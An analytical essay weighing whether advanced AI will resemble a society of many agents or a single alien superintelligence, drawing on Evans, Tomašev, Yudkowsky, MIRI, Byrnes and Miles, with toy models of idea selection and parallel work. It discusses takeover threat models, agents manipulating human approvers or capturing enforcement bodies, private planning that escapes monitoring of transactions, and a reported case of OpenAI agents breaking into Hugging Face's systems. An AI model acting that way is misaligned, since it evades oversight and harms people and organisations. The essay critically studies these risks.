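Evans and colleagues argue from history that the next great rise in intelligence will be social. They say the earlier ones came from new kinds of group, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language allowed knowledge to build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over longer periods than any one participant could manage. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a system of grain accounts without understanding its part in the economy, and they call the system "functionally more intelligent than he was".

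They think AI continues this sequence because language models learn from the written record of human social life. They expect billions of humans to work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, in combinations that change many times a day. An agent with a hard problem would divide it among copies of itself, and any copy that got stuck could do the same.

The history is less one-sided than the essay's account of it. The primate example rests on the social brain hypothesis, which holds that intelligence evolved largely to meet the mental demands of social life. Even if that is true, evolution met those demands with more capable brains, so individual minds improved along with the groups. The essay is also very short and gives little argument for its historical claims.

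Its practical proposal, "institutional alignment", doesn't depend on the history. Developers now align models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They point out that human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents, and they want AI systems in different parts of government to check one another and those used by companies. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for bias, while a court's AI tests whether another branch of government's risk assessments are constitutional.

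The courtroom analogy has a gap. A human judge and attorney are different people with different interests, but an AI judge and attorney could be two instances of the same model. Separate roles would then provide less of a check than they seem to.

Tomašev and colleagues expect general intelligence to appear first in a network of agents, largely for economic reasons. They argue that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. The network could become generally intelligent gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a much better system for dividing up the work. It might also include humans. If the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, they would still count the result as a patchwork intelligence, in a weaker sense.

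The hypothesis also relies on the weaknesses of single agents, and this premise has quickly become outdated. The paper gives most models a time horizon below three hours on software work, meaning they could complete only tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. METR, which measures these horizons, reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The more one agent can do alone, the less likely general ability is to appear first in a network. The argument about cost still holds, because a cheap specialist can be worth using even when a better generalist exists.

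Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: closed-off markets, minimum standards for each agent, constant monitoring and outside regulation. Many of the markets' rules come from finance. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries would pay a fee for making the database worse for everyone else. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suspiciously fast.

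The two remaining problems are who to blame when a group of agents does harm, and how to notice that a group has become dangerous. Corporate law is the proposed model for assigning blame, since it can hold a firm liable without first finding the guilty employee. The suggested way to detect a dangerous group is to look for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily and regularly solve problems that no member could solve alone.

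Proponents of the society model think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single mind, because regulators could supervise visible transactions without having to understand the inner workings of a neural network. This is probably the best practical argument for building AI as a society, whatever form it would otherwise take. The argument holds only as long as the important thinking shows up in the transactions. If a few agents can make long plans privately, regulators would have to understand several opaque minds.

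Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Agents could overwhelm or manipulate the humans who approve their actions. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones. Powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the central bodies that enforce the rules. And having four layers is much safer than having one only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons.

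Protected markets of this kind will not appear by default either. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, classifies agent economies by whether they were designed or simply arose, and by how freely they exchange with the human economy. The world is currently heading for the unplanned and fully open kind, in which agents take part in the ordinary economy. Institutional tools are also weakest, for now, against the dangers specific to networks of agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) offers a design for agent institutions and acknowledges its gaps. The design monitors single agents and pairs of agents, but it does not search the whole network for clusters that may be turning into something more powerful. It also leaves unsolved the problem, raised in *Institutional AI*, of agents that each behave well but still fail as a group.

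### Conversations inside a single model

Evans and colleagues also cite experiments for their claim that even a model that seems to be a single thinker reasons as a group does. The experiments come from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They are not independent support, because Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote both papers.

The experiments tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of working before they answer. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including a close relative of each. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the working for four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations.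 Kim and colleagues adjusted for the length of the working and found that DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its relative, DeepSeek-V3, to ask and answer its own questions, and 21.3 points more likely to change perspective. The differences between QwQ-32B and its relative were 45.9 and 37.8 points. These features were more common on harder problems.

Gemini also divided the working into separate voices and described the personality of each. In a chemistry problem it identified five, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions. To test this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned words to the right person 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent of the time with four. But all the debates had several speakers, so the test doesn't show that Gemini can distinguish a group from one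 person arguing with himself, which is the distinction that matters here.

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found an internal feature that becomes active when somebody in a conversation expresses surprise, with a word such as "Oh!". They tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, where one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model normally solved 27.1 per cent of the puzzles, but it solved 54.8 per cent when they strengthened the feature and 23.8 per cent when they reversed it.

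The score doubled, but it is not clear that conversation is responsible. When the team strengthened conversational features chosen at random, accuracy rose by only about 4 percentage points more than with random features of other kinds. Most of the gain therefore seems particular to the surprise feature. Strengthening that feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. Using statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute part of the gain to checking and similar habits, and a larger part to a direct effect of the feature. Even so, a simpler possible explanation is that a model that often stops and says "Oh!" is noticing its mistakes, which people also do when working alone.

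In the last experiments, researchers trained two small models on the same kind of puzzle. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, and its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent over 250 training steps. Its working also became more conversational, although this was not rewarded, and by step 120 it was referring to itself as "we".

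Kim and colleagues also first trained some models on worked solutions written as dialogue, and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologue. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen models scored about 38 per cent with dialogue and 28 per cent with monologue. For a Llama model of similar size, the scores after 150 steps were 40 and 18 per cent. This is better evidence than the surprise feature, because both groups were trained on the same problems and correct answers. However, the models were small and the puzzles simple, and the Qwen model given neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogue.

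Even if the results hold for large models as well, a dialogue inside one network is not a population. All the voices come from the same weights and the same context, and training rewards them together for a single answer. None of them can keep a secret from the others, earn money, quit or carry on after the answer is finished. A novelist may think better for having written an argument between two characters, but is still one person. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion, and they point out that some theories of human thought blur the same distinction. Evans and colleagues go further and call it a community conversation, though they too allow that social reasoning can take place within a single mind.

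The experiments therefore bear on how reasoning is organised, not on how many minds do it. They give some reason to think that structured disagreement improves reasoning, which would help anyone designing a team of agents. But they could equally support the single-mind picture, because if one network can get the benefits of a committee by imagining one, its owners have less need to assemble separate agents.

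## The case for a single alien mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks corporations and nations are poor models of a superintelligence because they consist of people. He lists the differences in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. If he is right, courts and auditors, which some people hope can restrain such systems, have never had to restrain anything like them.

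### What keeps corporations in check

Yudkowsky grants that corporations outdo individuals at work that many people can share. Boeing designs far better airliners than any one of its engineers could. Strategy is harder to share, and he compares it to the board game Go, which a company could play little better than its best player. Corporations often plan less cleverly than their own chief executives. Because every corporate plan comes from human minds, other humans can usually work out what a company is planning.

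A corporation also thinks no faster than its staff. It can hire ten thousand more engineers, but a chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the last still takes as long as it takes a person. A company can also do little to improve the brains it relies on. Very few have even tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on what will happen, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers. Cruder reforms usually just add bureaucracy.

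Employees also limit what a company will do. Yudkowsky writes that tobacco companies have sometimes behaved like psychopaths, but that their employees would still object to a plan that killed everyone, including themselves. Executives sometimes pass up profits because they fear prison. Rivals of the same size, governments, trading partners and public opinion limit the company from outside, and the people behind them think as fast as the people in the company and at least as well.

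Yudkowsky contrasts this with a paperclip maximiser, the standard imaginary example of an AI with an alien goal, which wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. It could think much faster than people. It could also redesign its own thinking, and each improvement could help it find the next. Given more computers, it could become one larger brain, whereas a company that hires more staff needs them to communicate in words. It could also run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. No part of it would object to killing people, because killing them would serve its goal.

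Such a system might also have no equals. Yudkowsky imagines two AI projects two months apart. If the leader's AI began to think at a thousand times human speed, it would have more than 160 years of thinking time before its rival reached the same point. It might use that time to invent a technology that let it ignore everyone else. The size of the lead would depend on how much each round of self-improvement yielded, which nobody knows.

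Most of these differences don't require a single mind. A population of AI instances would share several of them.

| Difference from a corporation | Would it hold for a population of AI instances? |
|---|---|
| No human staff who might refuse | Yes, though training might give the instances scruples of their own |
| Faster thinking | Yes, at 10 to 100 times human speed on Amodei's estimate |
| Power to redesign its own thinking | Yes, if the instances can retrain the model they run on |
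| One large brain with high internal bandwidth | No, as long as the instances communicate in text |
| Perfectly cooperative copies | Disputed, since the copies share weights but have separate tasks and contexts |
| No equals | Only if one population gets far ahead or rival populations join forces |
| A goal that calls for killing people | Depends on the goals that training produces |

Yudkowsky's list is a strong argument against the view that AI will be no worse than a corporation. It is a much weaker argument against Amodei's "country of geniuses", whose citizens have no human colleagues, think faster than people and could help train their successors.

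The main difference between the two pictures is the single large brain, whose parts can share information at higher bandwidth (more information in a given time) than separate minds can. An engineer with half an idea has to put it into words before a colleague can help, and much of it gets lost, whereas the parts of one brain don't have this problem. Today's AI instances have it because they mostly pass text to one another, but their developers chose this. If developers let instances exchange the numbers inside their networks directly, a population of them could become steadily more like one mind.

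### What the insect and plant comparisons mean

Defenders of the single-mind picture often say that people will be to a superintelligence what ants or weeds are to people. They may mean that people could not understand it, that people would be too slow to affect it, or that it would not care what happened to people. An AI could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, is about the gap in comprehension. He supposes that ants had got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by these humans. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. They have never studied disease, since no ant could have asked them to, so when the ants start dying they don't know what to do. In the second, the humans have more freedom and take deep satisfaction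 in killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and then kill them. The ants can't object, because they have no concept of a farm.

Stricter rules would prevent the farms but also stop the humans from helping. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain infection to them. In another memoir, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, the humans do whatever the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. A "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" decides, after some controversy, that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

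All these humans do what the ants have, in some sense, aligned them to do. Conitzer assumes that alignment is technically possible and argues that people still might not know what to ask for. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to govern AI through institutions. An auditor can check a company's books because she knows what a loan is, but she could not check a plan built from concepts that no human can learn.

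One reply is that AI might not far surpass people. It might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its reasoning slowly and with help, which no ant can do with human reasoning. Conitzer doubts this because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence. He also suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp, since physicists still have little intuitive feel for it after a century.

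The quantum example is weaker than it looks. Physicists make very accurate calculations with quantum theory, and engineers use it to design transistors. Mathematics and writing let people work with ideas they cannot picture, and ants have nothing comparable. This makes the comparison with ants less exact, though it doesn't prove that people could understand anything if someone explained it well enough.

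Conitzer himself finds it more realistic to worry about an AI that is far ahead of people in some abilities, such as speed, scale or engineering, and behind them in others. He suspects that many alignment researchers have this more modest kind of system in mind, whatever they call it. If so, much of their work is about something closer to a society of human-like minds, and may not apply to a mind as far beyond us as we are beyond ants.

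The gap in speed is much easier to establish. At a thousand times human speed, an AI would wait nearly three hours of its own time for a person who takes ten seconds to reply, and an hour's meeting would last about six weeks. People would seem to move about as much as plants do. A thousand times human speed is also Hanson's guess for a typical em, which thinks like the person it came from, so anyone who accepts the population picture can accept this speed-based plant comparison too. At Amodei's 10 to 100 times, the same reply would take between two and seventeen minutes, about as long as a colleague might take to answer an email.

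Some defenders of the single-mind picture see a nation of fast minds as the minimum to expect from advanced AI. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Every week they would do about two hundred years of research. MIRI thinks this nation alone could beat humanity, much as a modern army would beat a medieval one, and that a real superintelligence would think better as well as faster.

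MIRI's main evidence for such speeds is that transistors can switch millions of times faster than neurons can fire. This comparison is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks, because a language model needs more than a hundred billion arithmetic operations to produce part of a word. Research also involves waiting for experiments. MIRI concedes that a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. But it argues that a fast thinker would rely on careful simulation and few real tests, as designers of space probes do, and would favour microscopic machines or engineered organisms, which act quickly because they are small. These methods would shorten the delays, but nobody knows by how much.

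An AI's indifference to people is independent of how fast it thinks or how much it understands. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a building site. The builders don't hate the grass, but it is growing where they want to build. An AI with no interest in people might take the land, energy and materials they need to live. It might also remove them because they could build a rival AI. Or its factories might grow so fast that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

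A large gap in ability does not by itself produce this indifference. People exceed cats and rats in ability by about the same amount, yet treat the two very differently. The crabgrass comparison therefore needs a separate argument about what the AI would want. Dividing the AI into many minds would not protect people, since a million indifferent instances could clear the site as thoroughly as one.

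### Alien preferences

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to develop lasting goals that are only loosely related to what its developers trained it for. They also think it would beat people as easily as a chess program does.

MIRI's essay uses human evolution to explain how an AI's goals could differ from the ones its developers intended. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them many separate desires, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, rather than an overriding desire to pass on their genes. This taste led them to good nutrition until they learned to make junk food. Someone who knew only that evolution selects for reproduction would have been unlikely to predict that people would prefer their ice cream frozen. Similarly, developers reward behaviour they approve of, but the AI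 may come to want something that only accompanied that behaviour during training. The developers might not notice until the AI had the power to act on this different goal.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer people who would welcome a future with values unlike ours. They say that most possible minds would not value other perspectives or civilisations, so a superintelligence would probably use up the resources that any others depended on. But developers train models on human writing and then reward the behaviour they want, rather than choosing at random from all possible minds. The argument therefore depends on which minds this process tends to produce, and here it relies heavily on the comparison with evolution. MIRI admits that training is much less random than natural selection, though it thinks both processes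 find simple solutions first and build on them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers vague theory and parables instead of evidence. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and one of the three parts is entirely about an imaginary AI called Sable. The complaint is partly fair. Anyone writing about superintelligence has to extrapolate, because nobody can observe one before it exists. But a theory of how training affects a system's goals should be testable on the systems developers are training now, and parables don't test it.

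Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, supports the part of the argument about alien origins in *An Alien Mind*. He writes that developers grow AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimising step on an enormous amount of computing hardware. He says the result is not directly comparable to human intelligence. Because it comes from such a different process, people can't assume it holds human principles or applies them to new situations as a person would. He gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. The agents kept to the boundary against manipulating humans but ignored others that their training should also have taught them.

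This falls well short of showing that AI will be indifferent to people. A mind can be alien in Pachocki's sense without being hostile or working alone. He reports that OpenAI's newest model is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, although he thinks no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The AI systems he describes also collaborate with people and with one another.

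### One adversary or many

In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable is a single mind that thinks across hundreds of thousands of chips at once, in streams of numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its video version* explains that the video has Sable reason in words and run as many separate copies, to stay closer to today's language models.

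In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it hardly matters whether one AI or a collection of them carries out a plan to gain power at humanity's expense. They chose a single AI for their story partly because one about factions of AIs would be harder to write. They also think one system will probably get well ahead of the rest.

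They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction. Starting with a thousand neutrons, a reaction in which each neutron leads to 0.98 new ones has about 130 after a hundred generations, while a very similar reaction in which each leads to 1.02 has about 7,200. If AI has a similar threshold, a developer that is only slightly ahead could cross it alone. They add that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, and ChatGPT were each more or less alone in their class when they appeared.

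The historical examples also support the other side. As the supplement acknowledges, competitors later caught up with ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not use its lead to stop them. To win outright, one AI would have to do something decisive before the others crossed the same threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are guessing about this, and that companies might instead improve their systems at the same pace.

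If that happened, they would need the rival AIs to cooperate against people. A collection carrying out one such plan is an adversary by definition, so calling it a collection changes little. It is much less obvious that AIs from different companies would agree on a plan. The blog Bayesian Investor reports that Yudkowsky has argued that AIs of equal power would cooperate well enough to function as a single one. It contrasts this with the hope, from the book *Gaming the Future*, that many different AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution.

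Other writers count minds by their values. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined between one and five leading companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its best AIs. He described the result as "basically 10 minds" that would decide almost everything. With so few minds, modelling AI as a population looks misleading, but if their values differ, they are still not a single adversary.

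*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a critique of the book whose title it abbreviates, proposes an "AI Collective" as a counterexample to the claim that everyone would die. It argues that if a computer could answer every question and build tiny machines on request, it would be silly to deny that the computer was superintelligent just because it had many parts. The critique and the book agree that a collective could have the abilities of a superintelligence, but they disagree about whether it would have to be deadly.

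### A brain in a box

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives a different reason to expect one overwhelming AI. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence, and his subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", describes the kind of place where he thinks it could happen. He believes that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a later kind of AI will, one that learns as the human brain does. He guesses it will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

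Byrnes points to the brain as evidence that a better method exists. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about a hundred million similar units, which he takes to be one general learning system. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this one kind of brain invented farming, computers and rockets. Someone who takes up industrial design can learn the job with the brain she already has, and Byrnes expects the new AI to learn new jobs in the same way.

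He thinks it would need very little hardware, and guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could both train and run a mind as able and fast as a human's. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it, so inspecting a few giant data centres would not be enough to control its use.

This kind of AI would also improve very suddenly. Byrnes estimates that researchers would need zero to thirty person-years of work to get from the first version that seems at all relevant to human-level AI to superintelligence. AI 2027 allows millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes thinks the change would take two years at most and perhaps less than a week.

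This suddenness comes from a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models get most of their power by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, gives them no clear way to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games entirely by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes most of the effort, and getting it well past that takes little more. So the new AI would look unimpressive for a long time, and it would be almost superintelligent by the time anyone took it seriously.

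If Byrnes is right, a well-run society of weaker AIs would not protect people for long. He argues that a superintelligence could outbid or overpower moderately intelligent AIs even if they had been spreading through the economy for five years before it appeared. He thinks more stages would not help, because at least one would still be a big enough jump for the new AI to overwhelm everything that came before.

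His picture of advanced AI is odd for a defender of the single-mind view, because it is a population of human geniuses. He repeatedly imagines a million copies of John von Neumann, sped up, scaled up and telepathic. They form one adversary because they all come from one system and can share what they learn, and because nothing else in the world is anywhere near as capable.

An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a profitable method already. Byrnes answers that people sometimes miss good ideas for years, as they did with wheels on suitcases. But he also says that decades of work and billions of dollars have failed to reveal how the cortex works. The brain proves that a compact and powerful way of learning exists, but the last part of the search for it could still be long.

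The researcher Paul Christiano's work on gradual progress offers a more detailed reply. An AI that is less clever than a person can already be fast, large and easy to copy, which could make up for its lower intelligence. Brain-like systems would then become useful, and noticeable, well before they were superintelligent. Byrnes replies that progress is gradual only if something slows it down, and he can't think of anything that would hold such a system back for long once it had begun to work. But he may have missed something, since new technologies have often run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.

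The whole forecast also depends on language models falling short, which Byrnes says he doesn't argue for in the post. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people who work on AI safety and governance disagree with him. His test of real general intelligence is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview can complete software tasks that take a person at least sixteen hours, which is well short of that. But the trend counts against his view, and Pachocki, whose company builds language models, strongly expects that the present rate of progress could continue until AI is improving itself. Language models might even discover the brain-like method. Byrnes doubts that they will, but he says it would make little difference to his argument, because it is about what happens after the discovery.

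## Whether more and faster minds can do what a better mind does

Enough AI systems working together would do more work than any one person. It is less clear whether they could have ideas that no person could have, and much of the disagreement about the gap in ability is about this question. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, addressed it by asking whether corporations are superintelligent. He concluded that they partly are, because a company can combine the minds of its staff on some tasks but not on others.

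The easiest way to combine many minds is to have them specialise, as Boeing's engineers do. The company can then do more kinds of work than any one engineer, but it can't do any of them better than its specialists can. An airliner's wings, for example, are only as good as the wing specialists can make them.

Strategy games are much harder to divide up. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote. He won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had never put so much effort into any other game, so the crowd evidently played far better than its typical member. But a vote selects the most popular move, which may not be the best one anyone suggested.

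Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that he thinks a company the size of Microsoft, trying to win at Go in 2010, would have lost to the world champion. Six years later, Google DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by building a program, AlphaGo, rather than by pooling its employees' moves. Both sides of the argument can cite this example, one because a group of ordinary human minds built AlphaGo, and the other because AlphaGo won as a single better player.

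### The best of many ideas

A group can also ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one. Miles uses a toy model to estimate how much this helps. He supposes that the quality of a person's ideas follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of the ideas fall between 80 and 120. If n people each have one idea, independently of one another, the expected quality of the best is

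100 + 20 × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people m is 0.56, so their better idea averages about 111. For a hundred people m is 2.51, which gives 150, and for a thousand it is 3.24, which gives 165. (The figures Miles gives in the video are lower, at 107 for two people and about 135 for a thousand, and they do not fit a standard deviation of 20.)

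The returns diminish quickly. Going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, while going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 15. Miles leaves his viewers to work out the figure for seven billion people, which is about 228.

If the quality of ordinary minds' ideas is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, they would need about 3.5 million independent tries, on average, to produce an idea of quality 200. A somewhat better mind, with a mean of 120 and the same spread, would need only about 32,000. The better mind's advantage grows with the difficulty of the problem. For an idea of quality 250, the ordinary minds would need about 31 trillion tries and the better mind about 25 billion, so the ratio rises from about 110 to more than 1,200.

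The model therefore supports both pictures to some extent. Tens of millions of AI workers could make 3.5 million tries at a problem that mattered to them, which no human organisation could do, but they could not make 31 trillion. The model also can't represent an idea that ordinary minds would never have, because a bell curve gives ideas of every quality some chance, however small. Bostrom's chimpanzees, for example, lack language and would not reach quantum theory however many times they tried.

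### A thousand copies of one mind

Miles points out that real people's ideas are not independent, since they read the same books and make the same mistakes. This matters much more for AI instances, which share every weight. To include it in the model, suppose that the quality of each idea has two parts, one common to all the minds working on a problem and one particular to each mind. Choosing the best idea takes advantage only of the second part. If r is the correlation between any two minds' ideas, the formula becomes

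100 + 20 × √(1 − r) × m(n).

| Number of ideas | Independent minds | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 110 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 | 169 | 131 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a thousand copies do about as well as four independent minds, and a million do as well as ten. These figures are averages over many problems. If the model happens to approach a problem badly, so does every copy. When the part of an idea's quality that the copies share is one standard deviation below its average, the best idea from a thousand copies is worth only about 101.

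Nobody has measured r for the kind of work a country of geniuses would do, but there is evidence that language models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as expected, but the larger and more accurate models, surprisingly, had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

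Different models can give similar answers even on open-ended tasks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected fifty answers from each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

Neither result gives a value for r. Asking for a metaphor about time is also a weak test, because the task didn't reward originality and a company that wanted variety could give its instances different instructions, tools and reading material. It could also run models from several developers, though the leaderboard results suggest that this would help less than one might expect. People who multiply the number of instances by the ability of one instance are assuming that r is low, but the little evidence there is suggests that it is not.

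### Recognising a good idea

The toy model assumes that somebody can tell which idea is best. Miles thinks companies are often limited by this ability, because a good idea is no use if managers can't recognise it. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, expert commentators took its move 37 for a mistake, but the move helped it win. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose that move about once in ten thousand times. A team of ten thousand experts might therefore have suggested it once and then rejected it because most of them thought it was a mistake.

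Poor judgement is easy to add to the model. If the judge's scores have a correlation of c with the true quality of the ideas, the gain from choosing shrinks in proportion, to 20 × c × m(n). With a c of 0.5, the result from a thousand independent minds falls from 165 to 132. If the judge is another instance of the same AI model, it will also tend to score ideas too highly when they contain mistakes it would have made itself.

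This problem disappears where an easy and reliable test exists. Software can run a program's tests or check a mathematical proof line by line, so a population can generate enormous numbers of bad ideas and waste only computing power. Elsewhere the test may be as hard as the task. Miles notes that anyone can see a rocket is badly designed once it has exploded, but seeing it in the blueprints takes nearly the same skill as designing a good one.

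### Work that has to wait

Numbers also help a group to finish sooner, as long as the work divides. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the limit in 1967. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N).

Suppose a tenth of a job must be done in sequence and the rest can be divided evenly among workers. Ten workers would finish the job about 5.3 times as fast as one worker, and a hundred would finish it about 9.2 times as fast, but no number of workers could finish it 10 times as fast.

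Faster thinking also speeds up the sequential part, which is why Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond to one thing. Companies have high throughput but usually react more slowly than the people in them. He thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies, and a population of fast AI instances would not have it.

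But thinking is only part of most work. The same formula applies if s is the share of a project's time spent waiting for physical processes, such as cells growing or a factory making a part. If that share is a fifth, thinking 10 times faster speeds up the project 3.6 times, and thinking 100 times faster speeds it up 4.8 times. At the higher speed, a one-year project takes about eleven weeks, whereas it would take about four days if it involved no waiting.

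A better mind could spend less time waiting for experiments if, as MIRI argues, it would need few real tests. If it needs only a quarter as many experiments and also thinks 100 times faster, the overall speedup rises from 4.8 times to about 17 times. Having more minds can also shorten the wait when the experiments don't depend on one another, because a large enough organisation can run them all at once and discard most of the results. The organisation would also need more laboratories, which take longer to copy than minds.

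Amdahl's formula describes one job of a fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. A nation of AI workers would have thousands of projects under way, and workers waiting for one experiment could work on something else. The formula's limit therefore applies far more to how soon the nation could develop a particular weapon or cure than to its total output. Amodei's security adviser would worry about both, but the limit would only give him more time to prepare for a particular weapon.

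### Teams of agents against single agents

Developers now sell systems in which several AI agents share a task, and researchers have begun to test when this helps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team. They tested 180 combinations, using models from three developers and four kinds of task. They held the amount of computation fixed so that teams could not do better simply by using more of it.

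The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different parts of a company at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task in which every step changes what is possible next, all four kinds of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Mistakes also multiplied more when the agents worked independently than when a coordinator checked their work. Miles and Amdahl would roughly predict these results, except that neither predicts a team would do worse than one agent, as happened on the planning task.

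Teams also stopped helping, or made results worse, once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that holds generally, better models will make teams less useful for any given task, though people will presumably then give the teams harder tasks. The models date from 2025, so the threshold may have changed since.

Anthropic reported a larger gain in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent that delegated searches to several weaker ones outperformed a single agent by 90 per cent on the company's own test of research questions. Much of this gain came from using more tokens. On a related test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic also found that upgrading to the next version of its model improved performance more than doubling the old version's token budget did. This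 direct comparison favours a better mind over more computation, but a nation of AIs in a data centre would involve far more than a doubling.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is a good place to look for a difference in quality, because a proof is hard to find and software can check it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked about or made popular, and that nobody had settled by August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues such questions, chose ones that would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a human solved them. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

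OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, settled none. Astra costs about twice as much per token as Sol, so it settled those two with about half the text Sol could have produced for the same money.

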